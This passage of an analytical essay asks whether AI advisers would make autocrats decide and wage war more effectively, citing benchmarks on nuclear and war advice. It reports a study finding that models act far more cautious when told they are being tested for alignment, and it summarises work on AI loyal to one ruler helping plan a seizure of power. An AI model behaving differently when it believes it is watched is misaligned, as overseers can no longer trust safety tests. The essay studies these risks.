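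A ruler might also get different advice each time he asked. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying the country making the decision and asking every question five times. In scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of questions. Seven of the eight models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons most often when advising North Korea, which may be sensible for a state with few other means of defence. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures the models' tendencies rather than the quality of their advice.

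### Limits that greater ability would not remove

More capable models will probably overcome many of these weaknesses and may also get better at catching lies. The mechanics who painted Saddam's broken vehicles could not easily have forged months of matching fuel and repair records, and an AI that compared such records might have detected that the vehicles never moved.

Even a far more capable AI adviser cannot analyse facts that nobody recorded, and repression keeps many facts out of the record. Putkaradze notes that autocracies without much natural wealth tend to give the press more freedom in order to govern better. A ruler who restricted such a press because AI seemed to make it unnecessary would deprive the AI of one of its better sources.

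Other facts that a ruler needs do not yet exist when he asks for advice. In July 1990 the American government had not decided how it would respond to an invasion of Kuwait, so even a perfect adviser could only have told Saddam how likely each response was. With accurate odds, a ruler who takes ten independent gambles, each with a 70% chance of success, should still expect to lose about three.

Better advice also prevents only those wars that rulers start because they misjudge the odds. It does not stop a ruler whose goals are reckless, or one with so little to lose from defeat that he knowingly attacks with a one-in-five chance of winning.

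A ruler can also override good advice. If he accepts it, he still needs subordinates to act on it, and he may have chosen them for loyalty. In 2002, some Iraqi factory managers kept obstructing weapons inspectors even after Saddam ordered them to stop. If a plan needs four commanders to succeed at their tasks and each has an 80% chance, the plan has only a 41% chance of working. A good adviser would therefore propose simpler plans, but these would give up some of what a competent army could do.

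A ruler could get around this limit if AI also carried out his orders. Davidson and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems loyal to one person replace officials and soldiers. Fewer people could then botch an order or lie about the result, though the ruler would depend even more on whoever controlled the systems. These systems would need abilities far beyond those of current AI, and they would remove a restraint on rulers, who today need many people to obey them.

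### A more effective aggressor

An AI that corrected a ruler's mistakes could lead him to attack more of his neighbours or fewer, depending on how bold he already was. Suppose he could attack ten countries. He would have an 80% chance of beating each of five and a 20% chance of beating each of the others, but without good advice he cannot tell which are which, so he puts his chance at 50% against each. If he attacks only when he thinks his chance is above 60%, he attacks none of them. With accurate advice, he attacks the five weaker countries and wins about four of the wars. If he is willing to attack at anything above 40%, he attacks all ten without good advice and only the five weaker ones with it.

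An honest AI could also keep a brutal ruler in power. In the adviser example, a ruler has an 18% chance of surviving ten challenges with the able human and a 74% chance with the honest AI. Repression would also do her less harm. In Egorov and Sonin's theory, a ruler who kills her rivals has more to lose and so turns to weaker advisers, but she would have no reason to choose a weaker AI if nobody could bribe the stronger one.

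AI models do not seem to favour war when no one pressures them to. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The average rating was 20.7. But the probability of success affected the answers of 17 models more than any other factor, including civilian casualties. Generals who exaggerated the chance of victory could therefore sway an AI adviser towards recommending war, just as they could sway the ruler.

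Chupilkin also found that the average fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence telling the models that he was testing their alignment with human values. A model could therefore look more cautious in an official safety test than it would be when advising a ruler.

Whoever writes a model's instructions can also make it more aggressive. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that a small model playing France in Diplomacy won nine games out of ten, up from three, after researchers changed only its instructions to encourage attacks and risk-taking. The sample is small, and the game rewards conquest.

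The invasion of Ukraine shows how much an AI's advice would depend on what the ruler asked. A capable AI might have warned Putin that Ukrainians would resist an occupation if he had asked whether to invade. If he had asked how to take Kyiv, it might have told him to wait until summer, bring more troops and prepare a fallback. The analysts who studied the captured orders thought the operation might have succeeded with competent execution alone.

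### Whether democracies would gain as much

Elected leaders can use the same systems, so autocracies would lose their disadvantage only if AI helped them more than it helped democracies. It probably would help them more at the first stage, choosing advisers, because an elected president who appoints an able rival risks losing an election rather than his life, and so has less need of an adviser without ambitions. Democracies should benefit more at the reporting stage, because their AI could check official claims against a free press, court records and independent statistics. Both kinds of government could gain when a leader reads the advice, since Kennedy's advisers and the analysts of Iraq's weapons also failed to test their assumptions.

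The gap between the two could therefore shrink in absolute terms but grow in relative terms. Suppose that in every hundred major decisions an autocracy makes 15 serious errors because of weak analysis and 15 because of bad information, while a democracy makes 12 and 5. If AI prevented 80% of the first kind and 30% of the second, the autocracy's errors would fall from 30 to 13.5 and the democracy's from 17 to about 6. The autocracy would avoid more errors than the democracy, but it would go from making about 1.8 times as many errors to about 2.3 times as many. These numbers are invented, but the relative gap would grow whenever AI was better at correcting weak analysis than false reports.

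Even in open societies, AI does not automatically get good information. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI, while some campaign websites allow them. Models then repeat politicians' claims without the reporting needed to check them.

Much also depends on who in a democracy can use the best systems. In 2002 Congress relied on the same intelligence agencies as the president when it authorised force against Iraq. If legislators had their own AI and access to the secret evidence, they could test the government's case before they voted. If only the president's office had such a system, it could more easily outargue the people meant to check it. Davidson and colleagues warn that a head of state with exclusive access to very capable AI could even use it to plan a seizure of power.
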